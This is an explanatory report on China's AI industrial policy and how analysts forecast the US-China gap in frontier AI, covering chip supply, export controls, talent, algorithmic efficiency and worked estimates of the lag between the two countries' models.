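# China's AI industrial policy and its influence on global AI development

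## China's place in an AI forecast: the background

China is the only country besides the United States where several companies build AI models close to the best in the world. In March 2026, seven of the 28 highest-ranked large language models (the systems behind chatbots and coding agents) on the Artificial Analysis index came from Chinese developers, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since 2017. It supports the field through industrial policy, which is the use of government money, procurement, planning targets and protection from foreign rivals to build up chosen industries.

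AI forecasters disagree about how much weight to give all this. Some see a close race between two countries, and others barely mention China. They disagree partly because they are predicting different things.

### Four things a forecast may predict

An AI forecast may concern when a capability arrives, who has it first, how widely people use it, or what governments do about it.

Forecasts of timing usually pick a milestone, often artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, though definitions vary by author. Another milestone is automated AI research, where AI systems do the work of AI researchers and could speed up further progress. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), who work with an American forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, concluded in November that AI able to replace the best human researchers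 will likely arrive in 2027. Their biggest piece of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that the American developer Anthropic now makes progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI. A forecaster can get from that estimate to 2027 without knowing anything about China. China comes into the forecast later, as a country that could probably steal the methods for building such a system. But the forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows down, and fear of a Chinese rival is one reason an American company or government might refuse to.

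A forecast of which country will lead in AI can hardly leave out China. *Why America Wins*, an earlier essay from the AI Futures Project, put the American share of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 at about 75 percent, China's at 15 and everyone else's at 10. The group's scenario nonetheless had China only three to six months behind through 2028, on the reasoning that a single project's chips matter more than a country's total. If China pooled most of its chips in one national effort, that effort would have 10 percent of the world's supply, against 15 to 20 percent for the leading American company. The group also expects China to be in a strong position if the decisive burst of progress comes only in the 2030s, so a forecast that gets the timing wrong could also be wrong about who leads.

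Diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by firms, governments and people. A country can strongly influence the diffusion of AI even if its models trail the frontier. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chan (2026) told a US congressional committee that American models keep a clear lead in performance, but that Chinese models have overtaken them in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. Downloads are a loose measure of use, and American companies earn far more from their models. Still, a forecast of which model a cost-conscious startup in Africa or Japan will build on would be badly wrong if it left out China.

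Much of American AI policy exists because of China. American and allied export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. In November 2026 the US government extended its controls to data centres in other countries that rent computing power to Chinese firms, and added licence requirements for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). A Malaysian data-centre operator therefore has to consider China even if no Chinese model ever takes the lead.

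### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Building one takes compute, algorithms, data, talent, capital and electricity, and China's position differs across these inputs. Analysts often express the combined result as a model gap, which is how many months the best Chinese model trails the best American one on a stated measure. The gap depends on the measure, since a model can be close on a coding test and much further behind on long, unsupervised work.

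Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it depends on the number and quality of chips. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) ranks it as the most important ingredient, though Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and the paper argues for keeping America ahead. To add up different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, which measure an AI chip's peak speed as a multiple of the Nvidia H100's, first shipped in 2022. The unit ignores memory, where Chinese chips also trail Nvidia's. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip, is the scarcest part in Chinese chip production. The other well-known obstacle is that China cannot buy EUV lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip circuits and are sold only by ASML of the Netherlands.

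Algorithms determine how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of compute. Mixture-of-experts designs, for example, save compute by using only part of a model on each piece of text. Chan describes how Chinese developers have relied heavily on such savings because they have fewer chips. The AI Futures Project doubts that either country can hold a large lead in algorithms for long, because researchers publish papers and change employers, and rivals can learn a lot about a model by querying it. It also points out that testing new algorithms takes compute, so a shortage of chips slows algorithm research too.

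AI models are trained on text and code written by people and, increasingly, on material produced by other models. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers use it legitimately on their own models. The *China Bulletin* (2026), written by staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, accuses Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale through fraudulent accounts. If distillation matters as much as the accusers think, part of China's progress depends on American progress, and China would find it hard to close the gap with American models by distillation alone.

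China is strong in AI talent. Half of the world's top-tier AI researchers in 2025 were born there, according to *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026). But that figure counts birthplaces, and American laboratories recruit worldwide, including from China.

The United States has a large lead in AI investment. Chan compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026.

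China has an advantage in electricity, having added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. Yet Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* estimates that American data centres used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, while Chinese ones used about 140. A country needs chips before it needs the power to run them, so China's spare electricity will matter more if its chip supply grows or if American companies run short of grid connections.

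### Who decides and who builds

The leadership of the Chinese Communist Party sets the direction of policy. *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026) explains that the Five-Year Plan, the country's main policy blueprint, follows detailed guidelines from the Party's Central Committee. The State Council, the executive branch of the government, turns the Party's priorities into national policy, and ministries then write the plans for particular industries.

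Two of these ministries matter most for industrial policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) handles economic planning. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, trace its growing influence over AI after 2022, when the economy was weak and leaders wanted growth. One sign of that influence is that the NDRC was the second of seven bodies to sign China's 2023 rules on generative AI, because the order of signatures indicates rank. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, signed first. Its main concern is what people can read and say online. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees industry. It issued a three-year action plan for AI companies in December 2017, five months after the State Council's national plan. DigiChina's *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020* has the text in English.

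Provinces and cities, which sit below the ministries, do much of the spending. AI Plus is China's national programme to put AI to use across the economy and government. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025) is addressed to every provincial government and ministry, but local leaders choose their own targets. Liaoning, an industrial province in the north-east, had already announced that it would build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provinces and cities also compete for talent and companies with subsidies, research parks and guidance funds, which are state-backed funds meant to steer investment to priority industries. The central government also has a guidance fund, a national venture capital fund of $138 billion.

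This competition gets things built quickly but wastes money. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, a contributor to DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone wanted the capacity.

*China's AI Policies*, by Jernite, Chen and colleagues, stresses the legal force of China's plans: government bodies across the country must follow the Five-Year Plan, and central money goes first to the projects in it. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the DigiChina forum, sees the plans as high-level guidance that leaves Beijing flexible on the details. Both can be right, because the duty to follow the plans falls on officials, while companies mostly respond to incentives. So for a forecaster, a target in a Chinese plan is decent evidence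 of what officials will try to fund, but much weaker evidence of what engineers will achieve.

Most of the companies that build China's AI models are private. Yu quotes an official slogan, "The government builds the stage, enterprises put on the show." Jernite and colleagues counted 15 Chinese organisations that released an original open-weight model of at least 250 billion parameters between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, compared with four American ones. Their count excludes American companies that keep their largest models closed. The state can still intervene in private companies. After DeepSeek became famous, provincial officials reportedly began to screen its potential investors, and some of its staff reportedly handed in their passports.

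The names that come up most often are these:

- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen family of models and is the closest Chinese equivalent to an American cloud giant.
- ByteDance, the owner of TikTok and its Chinese sister app Douyin, also sells AI cloud services.
- Tencent runs WeChat, the messaging and payments app that almost everyone in China uses, and is expanding its cloud business abroad.
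- DeepSeek, a startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, became known worldwide for its R1 model.
- Moonshot AI is the startup behind the Kimi models.
- Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, is a model developer whose shares now trade on the stock market.
- Huawei, the telecoms equipment maker, designs the Ascend AI chips and accounted for about half of Chinese companies' AI chip sales in their home market in 2025.

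### The main events since 2017

Singer and Sheehan find a cycle in Chinese policy. When leaders see China as technologically weak, they loosen rules to help companies grow, and when they see it as strong, they tighten control, as they did in the crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022.

- July 2017: The State Council issues its first national AI plan, the *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), with the goal of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its drafters admit that China lacks major original results in core algorithms and high-end chips.
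- October 2022: The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The announcement is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The early effect is modest, because Chinese firms have stockpiled chips and Nvidia designs new ones that comply with the rules. The following month OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and Chinese leaders discover that their companies have fallen behind.
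- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. Singer and Sheehan judge that it put Chinese models squarely at the global frontier. The AI Futures Project is less impressed and thinks that Western models of the same period probably offered better performance for their price.
- August 2025: The State Council publishes AI Plus, with targets for 2027, 2030 and 2035.
- March 2026: China's legislature approves the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030. It contains 52 mentions of AI, by the count of the economist Martin Chorzempa, up from six in the plan of 2021.
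- November 2026: The United States moves against the renting of advanced chips abroad. The new rule takes effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, after four years in which the controls have widened "in fits and starts".

### Where the views part

Analysts who agree on most of these facts still reach different conclusions. The AI Futures Project and Anthropic are among those who think a chip shortage will keep China behind, at least for the next few years. Others think China will catch up given enough time. Chan lends this view some support, since he expects export controls to slow China's AI now and perhaps speed up its chip industry later. A third group thinks China is competing mainly on the use of AI rather than racing to AGI. Chan leans this way too, and Arcesati, in *China's next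 five-year bet on AI*, sees Beijing betting heavily on self-reliance and diffusion with no guarantee of success.

The views differ on several questions that evidence can help settle. One is how much computing power China can make, buy, rent or smuggle. Another is how far its models trail American ones, and how far they would trail without American models to learn from. People also disagree about whether China's leaders want AGI or a more productive economy, whether state money speeds companies up or mostly pays for idle data centres, and how long firms that give their models away can afford to keep training new ones. A further question is whether the United States would build AI more slowly if China were further behind. Some of the forecasts can now be checked. The AI Futures Project's scenario had China start to pool its chips in a single national project in 2026, a year that is nearly over.

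## The view that a shortage of chips keeps China behind

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire argues that China already equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and trails only in computing power. He thinks this gap is enough to keep China behind, because the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, while Huawei will produce at most about 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

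The US government can also defend America's lead in chips in a way it could not defend a lead in ideas. The best AI chips are made by the Taiwanese company TSMC, which depends on machines from America and its allies, so the US government has a say in who gets them.

### From shares of chips to months of lag

*Why America Wins* (2025) quantifies this view and explains the assumptions about China in AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, which also published the paper. It starts from America's fivefold lead in advanced AI chips, which the group expects to last through 2027. The group estimates that Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and that export controls make their compute about 60 percent more expensive. On these estimates, China adds roughly one unit of compute for every six that America adds, which is close to the existing ratio.

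No single developer controls all of a country's chips, though. The essay estimated in 2025 that Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. In the scenario, China pools two-thirds of its chips by 2027, while American chips stay scattered among competitors. The gap between the two leading projects is therefore only 1.5-fold to twofold, compared with fivefold between the countries, which is why the group puts China only three to six months behind.

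The essay gives no formula for turning shares into months, but a simple one comes close. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a technical supplement to AI 2027, has the leading company's compute growing 3.4-fold a year. Suppose a follower's compute grows at the same pace and both sides use their chips equally well. If the leader has *r* times as much compute, the follower is 12 × ln(*r*) ÷ ln(3.4) months behind. A twofold lead is then worth about seven months, and a 1.5-fold lead about four. The same formula shows what happens when the assumptions about China change:

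| Assumption | Chinese effort's share of world compute | Leading American company's share | American advantage | Rough lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China pools two-thirds of a 15 percent share (AI 2027) | 10% | 15–20% | 1.5–2× | 4–7 months |
| China pools two-thirds of a 10 percent share | 6.7% | 15–20% | 2.3–3× | 8–11 months |
| No pooling; all Chinese work on AGI counted together | 2–3% | 15–20% | 5–10× | 16–23 months |
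| No pooling; one company with DeepSeek's share in 2025 | 1% | 15–20% | 15–20× | 27–29 months |

Pooling matters more here than the supply of chips. Cutting China's national share by a third adds about four months to the lag, while leaving its chips scattered adds a year or more, because most of China's AI compute is used for other work. Dean estimates that Chinese users had about 14 percent of the world's AI compute in late 2024, counting much of the capacity in Malaysia and Singapore, but put only a fifth of it into building AGI. That fifth is about 3 percent of the world's AI compute, though the forecast elsewhere gives 2 percent. China could raise this to 12 percent by putting nine-tenths of its compute into AGI, without increasing its share of the world's chips. Whether it does so depends on what its leaders want from AI.

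The AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China. They include weak enforcement of the chip controls, hardly any pooling in America, and almost complete pooling in China, which the government achieves in about a year. If any of these proves wrong, the American lead widens. The group thinks enforcement alone could determine whether America has a slight lead in 2027 that nearly vanishes by 2030 or a strong one that lasts to 2035 or beyond.

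Later measurements fit the American half of the calculation well but suggest that the Chinese half was too high. The research group Epoch AI uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. Its *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 percent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips China makes itself. Chinese companies owned a smaller share, just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), which leaves out smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. China's share is larger when measured by electricity use instead of computing speed, because its chips use more power for the same work. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts it at about 11 percent by that measure.

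Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the leading American company, used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Its compute was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI started at 10 percent and those rates held for two more years, its share would reach about 18 percent, the same share AI 2027 gave the leading company. The second row of the table may therefore be a better starting point than the first.

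However, the formula has a serious weakness. For early 2025, when OpenAI had five to ten times DeepSeek's compute, it gives a lag of 16 to 23 months, but the AI Futures Project itself put all the big companies in both countries within about a year of each other. The project attributed this to how quickly algorithms leak to rivals. A follower who can copy needs less compute than a pioneer, so the longer lags in the table would appear only if copying became much harder.

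### Anthropic's case for a longer lead

Anthropic forecasts a bigger lead than the AI Futures Project does because it thinks the United States can make copying harder. In the first of the two scenarios in its May 2026 paper, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028 and their lead is growing. The paper uses Mythos Preview as an example, a model that can find and combine software vulnerabilities on its own and that Anthropic released only to selected partners in April 2026. In that scenario, if an American company made a comparable advance in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030.

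The argument depends on compute and algorithmic progress reinforcing each other. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and will find more ways to improve its algorithms. Each improvement makes all of its chips more productive, so the developer with the most chips benefits most. Anthropic calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute". It expects the process to speed up as AI models do more of the research, since the leader would also have the best models working on their successor.

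This conflicts with what the AI Futures Project says about leaks, because an advantage in finding algorithms does not compound for long if they reach rivals within months. Anthropic's scenario avoids the problem only by assuming that America stops the leaks as well as the chips. In that scenario, the US government has acted against smuggling, the rental of chips in foreign data centres, gaps in the controls on chipmaking machines, and distillation by Chinese companies. The government's November 2026 rule on rented chips addresses one of these. In the paper's other scenario, the government leaves the gaps open and China stays close.

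Anthropic does not show how it arrived at 12 to 24 months. By the formula above, a lag of that size requires the leading American developer to have between 3.4 and about 12 times as much compute as its closest Chinese rival. The paper cites one study's estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If chips were as spread out in China as in America, China would be almost two years behind. If China pooled two-thirds of its chips, while the leading American company held a fifth to a quarter of America's, the lag would be 12 to 14 months. So even with a national project, China would still lag by about the low end of Anthropic's range, provided the controls work as well as the study assumes and copying stops.

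The paper describes competition on four fronts:

- Intelligence: which countries develop the most capable models.
- Domestic adoption: which countries make the best use of AI in business and government.
- Global distribution: whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on.
- Resilience: which countries stay politically stable through the economic upheaval.

Anthropic ranks intelligence first because it expects the best models to bring the largest military advantages and win the most customers. But it accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. Both also depend on compute, since a company still needs chips to serve users after it has trained a model.

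Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it proposes, because they would cut its Chinese competitors' supply of chips and their access to its products. The AI Futures Project has no model to sell and would prefer that both countries stop racing, but it also wants much stricter enforcement of the chip controls.

Some of the best evidence that the controls hurt comes from Chinese companies. McGuire notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to compute as its biggest constraint, most recently in a technical paper from December 2025. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying American chips to China "huge, really huge". These companies have a reason to complain because they want to buy more chips, but their complaints contradict their government's claim that the controls are futile.

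### Heim's variant: equal models, unequal numbers

In April 2025, Lennart Heim, a compute specialist at the think tank RAND, argued that a shortage of chips can keep China behind even if its models are as good as America's. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, he predicted that China would probably draw level on model capabilities that year, but that this would matter less than people thought. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, so a country short of chips can still train an excellent one. However, it cannot run that model at large scale or develop many others alongside it.

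Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly in 2025 between research and development and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments, and less went to the final training runs. A Chinese developer could match one of those runs and still have far less compute than OpenAI left for experiments and customers.

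Heim suggests thinking of AI systems as virtual employees. An economy can employ only as many as its chips can run, so America, with roughly ten times China's compute, could employ roughly ten times as many. They could work on drug discovery, logistics or AI research itself, and the extra growth would add up over the years. The tenfold figure may be too high. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a republication of the essay, includes a chart showing America with 77 percent of the world's compute and China with 12 percent, a ratio of a little over six to one.

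The number of virtual employees also depends on how much compute each one needs, and the mixture-of-experts designs that Chinese developers favour reduce that amount. If a Chinese model can do the same job with half the compute, a sixfold or tenfold advantage shrinks to threefold or fivefold. China's chip supply also doesn't limit the use of Chinese models abroad as tightly as Heim implies, because users there can run open-weight models on their own chips. The shortage mainly constrains work inside China and the services Chinese companies sell from their own data centres.

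Heim also did not expect Chinese parity to last. The largest training runs had grown from two chips in 2012 to hundreds of thousands in 2025. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200s, and that such a cluster would cost more to power and be much harder to engineer. His prediction of parity in 2025 now looks too favourable to China, given that in May 2026 Anthropic still judged American models to be at least several months ahead. But his main argument does not depend on that prediction. Total compute is of little help in forecasting who will first reach a given capability. It matters much more for forecasting how many people will use AI in each country, or how much AI research each can automate.

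### Does scarcity make Chinese developers more efficient?

The main objection is that developers who are short of chips learn to do more with less. Besides mixture-of-experts, Chan cites a form of sparse attention that DeepSeek developed, in which a model relates each piece of text to only selected earlier pieces. Critics of U.S. export controls also see the results as evidence against the controls. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the model gap shrank from an estimated 12 to 14 months to about two or three while Washington was tightening the controls.

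DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the usual example. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley et al., 2025) compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1, which performed about as well or worse. DeepSeek used 2.8 million chip-hours for training and Meta used 30.8 million, although Meta had better chips. That suggests an elevenfold saving, but the two models differ in many ways, and some people doubt DeepSeek's figures. The AI Futures Project thinks DeepSeek owed its success largely to chips it had bought just before the controls took effect.

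Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, disputes the objection that scarcity helps Chinese researchers by making them more efficient in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He argues that American researchers already look for efficiencies as hard as they can, because more efficient training is valuable however many chips they have. He adds that if scarcity helped, strict safety rules that made training more expensive would help American companies, which nobody who makes the argument seems to believe. This is a good reply to the claim that scarcity is a net benefit, but it is less effective against the weaker claim that scarcity changes what researchers work on and so recovers part of what they lose.

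Anthropic answers that finding efficiencies also takes compute. The AI Futures Project has modelled an extreme case in which AI multiplies the number of top researchers by a thousand while the supply of chips stays the same. In its model, progress speeds up only 25-fold, because the researchers have to wait for chips to test their ideas. The historical record is less favourable to Anthropic's argument.

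In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the hardware used to develop each one. About half needed no more than eight H100 chips. He concluded that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. His method counts only the experiments in the published papers, so it leaves out failed attempts, most later tests at full scale, and whatever closed laboratories keep secret. The hardware used to develop new innovations roughly doubled each year, and if that continues, the median one will need about 1,000 H100s in 2028. But DeepSeek's 1 percent of world compute in early 2025 was already about 100,000 H100-equivalents. A shortage on that scale would hardly stop a Chinese developer from testing any one idea, but it would limit how many ideas the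 developer could test at once and how many it could try in a full-sized model.

A second reply is that the largest efficiency gains favor developers with more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern improvements from small language models and measured how much compute each had saved. Most saved less than twofold, and all of them together saved less than tenfold. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, saved more on harder targets. Compared with its predecessor, it cut the compute needed about 8-fold for an easy target and about 29-fold for a harder one. By their extrapolation, the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88 percent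 of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. Both help large developers more than small ones. But the extrapolation is a long one, because the models they tested had at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model.

Sanderson and colleagues reach a more mixed conclusion. They found savings that work at any scale, up to 3.5-fold in their own experiments, and expect these to let a country with few chips keep advancing. But they class mixture-of-experts, a technique Chinese developers adopted to cope with scarcity, among the methods that help mostly at large scale. If they are right, it would help an American company with ten times the chips even more.

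The broadest statistical evidence also favours compute, at least for the very best models. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models on a test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to training compute. From the first period in their data to the last, the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold, while algorithmic progress shared across the industry was worth only a 7.5-fold increase in compute. DeepSeek does not stand out for efficiency in these results. It got about 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft got about 60 times as much. However, the data end in March 2025, and the study measures compute by multiplying a model's parameters by the amount of its training text. This measure leaves out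 reinforcement learning, which has since taken up much more of developers' effort.

Below the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers needed to reach a fixed, modest score fell 50-fold over the period, a more encouraging result for a country with few chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes how such savings affect a race. A large investor reaches a capability first, and a poorer rival reaches it once efficiency has improved further, but by then the same improvements have carried the large investor to a much higher level. On this account, a Chinese developer can keep reaching what American models could do a year or so earlier, at a falling cost, but can't close the gap until it has more chips.

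## The view that China will catch up if there is enough time

People who expect China to catch up mostly accept that American companies have far more compute today. They think China can overcome its chip shortage in time, and that America will find it harder to match China's engineers, construction, electricity, manufacturing scale and its state's ability to pursue one aim for decades. An academic quoted in The Stanford Review's *How China's Energy Supremacy Threatens U.S. AI Dominance* says of semiconductors that the question "isn't about whether, but when".

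Dan Wang's *2025 letter* gives one of the fullest versions of the argument. Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, predicted in 2019 that Chinese workers who make most of the world's goods with the latest tools would eventually learn to make the tools too. He now regards Chinese technological success as the rule, with two exceptions, semiconductors and aviation. China had a third of America's electricity generating capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times America's in 2024. He thinks China might do better once compute is no longer the main bottleneck, unless America builds more power stations and revives its manufacturing. However, it is difficult to forecast China's progress in AI from his rule, because semiconductors, the industry that matters most for AI, are an exception to it.

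Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, takes an even longer view. In a June 2025 interview with *People's Daily*, which Schneider (2025) translated in *Huawei Founder on US v China and Basic Research*, he said that AI "will take decades or centuries to unfold". He listed China's advantages as hundreds of millions of young people, ample electricity and the world's most developed communications network. On that timescale, a few years' lag in chips hardly matters. Ren is less consistent about the chips. He said that Huawei's were a generation behind America's, then that there was no need to worry about them because large clusters made up the difference. Ren has a reason to overstate Huawei's abilities because he sells chips, but Schneider points out that the company also has a reason to understate them, since Washington might then relax its controls.

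Chinese AI developers disagree about their chances of taking the lead. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, which ChinaTalk translated in *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), a moderator asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Yao Shunyu, a Tencent researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thought the probability "quite high". He said Chinese companies quickly reproduce what others have shown to be possible and often improve on it, as they did with electric vehicles. But he said success would depend on several conditions, including a breakthrough in lithography and more researchers willing to take risks. Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the probability at 20 percent and called that very optimistic. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models might still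 be widening, because American companies keep most of theirs closed.

Yao's precedent is better evidence that China can catch up than that it can lead, because it involves copying things that already work. It is also an imperfect guide to chips, because Chinese chipmakers can't buy the best foreign machinery, as Chinese carmakers could.

### Where the researchers are

Talent has changed the fastest of China's lasting strengths. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) uses papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and defines an author's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. In 2019, 29 percent of all authors came from China, but only 11 percent of all authors worked there, compared with 59 percent in the United States. By 2022, nearly half came from China and 28 percent worked there, while the share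 working in the United States had fallen to 42 percent.

More researchers with a Chinese first degree now stay in China. In 2019, 37 percent of authors with such a degree worked or studied there. By 2025 nearly 70 percent did, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. If about half of the 2025 authors took their first degree in China, as Yu's figures suggest, then roughly 35 percent of the world's top researchers trained in China and now work or study there. That would put China close to the United States but not far ahead of it.

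In broader counts, China has either a bigger lead or none at all, depending on whom they include. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than America, Britain and Europe combined. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which also counts developers, finds more AI talent in the United States than in any other country. However, it also finds that the number of researchers and developers moving there has dropped 89 percent since 2017, and 80 percent in the last year alone.

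Most Chinese researchers who had already moved to America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang tracked 100 top Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had moved to Chinese ones. It may be too early to judge, because Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas* finds that Chinese researchers who return tend to do so after seven to ten years. Even a few returnees can make a large difference. Yang Zhilin, for example, returned after a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and founded Moonshot AI. China may also no longer need many returnees, because Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* notes that DeepSeek built its breakthrough model with a team educated entirely in China.

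### How much can talent do without chips?

The AI Futures Project replies that talent matters less than it seems when compute is scarce. It grants for the sake of argument that China might one day have two to four times America's research talent, but concludes from its model of a thousandfold increase that such an advantage "barely even registers".

The group's own figures suggest otherwise. If the speed of progress rises as a power of the amount of talent, a 25-fold gain from a 1,000-fold increase gives an exponent of ln(25) ÷ ln(1,000), or about 0.47. Doubling the talent then makes progress 1.4 times as fast, and quadrupling it makes progress 1.9 times as fast. In November 2026, the same group sharply shortened its forecasts after estimating that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. The two speeds may not measure quite the same thing, but a gain of this size is clearly worth having.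 The calculation may even underestimate the gain from the first few doublings, because a thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, and each should help less than the one before if compute becomes a tighter bottleneck.

China's researchers would have fewer chips to share, though. The simplest way to include this is to give compute the remaining exponent, 0.53, so that doubling both talent and compute doubles the speed of progress. With a fifth of America's compute, China would then progress as follows:

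| China's research talent compared with America's | Speed of Chinese progress compared with America's |
|---|---|
| Equal | 42% |
| Twice as much | 58% |
| Four times as much | 81% |
| Six times as much | 98% |

This rough calculation covers only the search for better methods. A country also needs compute to train large models with those methods and to run them. Still, the calculation suggests that the AI Futures Project is right that talent alone won't close the gap but wrong that talent hardly matters. The first row is closest to the NeurIPS figures for top researchers, so China could gain a large advantage in talent but doesn't have one now.

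Lin's account of his own work supports the group's main point. He said serving customers already took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI and others could put huge amounts into research on next-generation models. Yao described another limit, which extra chips would not remove. He said Chinese researchers prefer safe problems, and few will work on something like continual learning, where nobody knows whether it can be done. Both men were describing companies that are good at following, which can bring a country close to the frontier but is not enough to pass it.

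### Automated AI research in 2027, 2030 or 2035

Astral Codex Ten describes China's plan as a ten-year effort to match American chip production while trying to keep its models no more than one to two years behind. Whether ten years is soon enough for China to catch up depends on when the decisive progress in AI comes. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if America enforces its export controls weakly, and in the late 2030s if it enforces them strictly.

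A little arithmetic shows how much difference the date makes. By Epoch AI's estimates, America has received about seven times as much AI compute as China. The table gives the growth China would need each year from the end of 2026, assuming that America's compute triples every year:

| Automated AI research arrives at the end of | Yearly growth needed to match America | Yearly growth needed to reach half of America's compute |
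|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 22-fold | 11-fold |
| 2030 | 4.9-fold | 4.1-fold |
| 2035 | 3.7-fold | 3.5-fold |

America's compute will probably not triple every year until 2035, but slower growth there would lower China's targets in proportion, because they depend on the ratio between the two countries' compute. The title of a Chinese commentary from November 2026, translated in Cowhig (2026), *2026: On US – PRC Chip Competition*, says that the relative gap in chips is narrowing while the absolute gap widens. If so, China is catching up on the measure that matters for the lag between models. But Anthropic cites a projection in which the relative gap widens too, with Huawei's output halving as a share of Nvidia's, to 2 percent in 2027. Each year that the relative gap widens makes China's later targets harder to reach.

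If automated research arrives in 2027, China's long-term strengths have no time to take effect. A chip factory started today would come too late. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed about five years to produce chips there, as a participant notes in the debate under *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think*. Electricity doesn't help much without chips to use it. China should therefore carry little weight in a forecast of when automated research arrives or who has it first. It still matters as a follower, and Lifland and colleagues think it might steal the finished model as well as the methods. Its usual lag would also matter more, because when progress runs at twice its historical speed, a country six months behind is missing a year's worth of ordinary progress.

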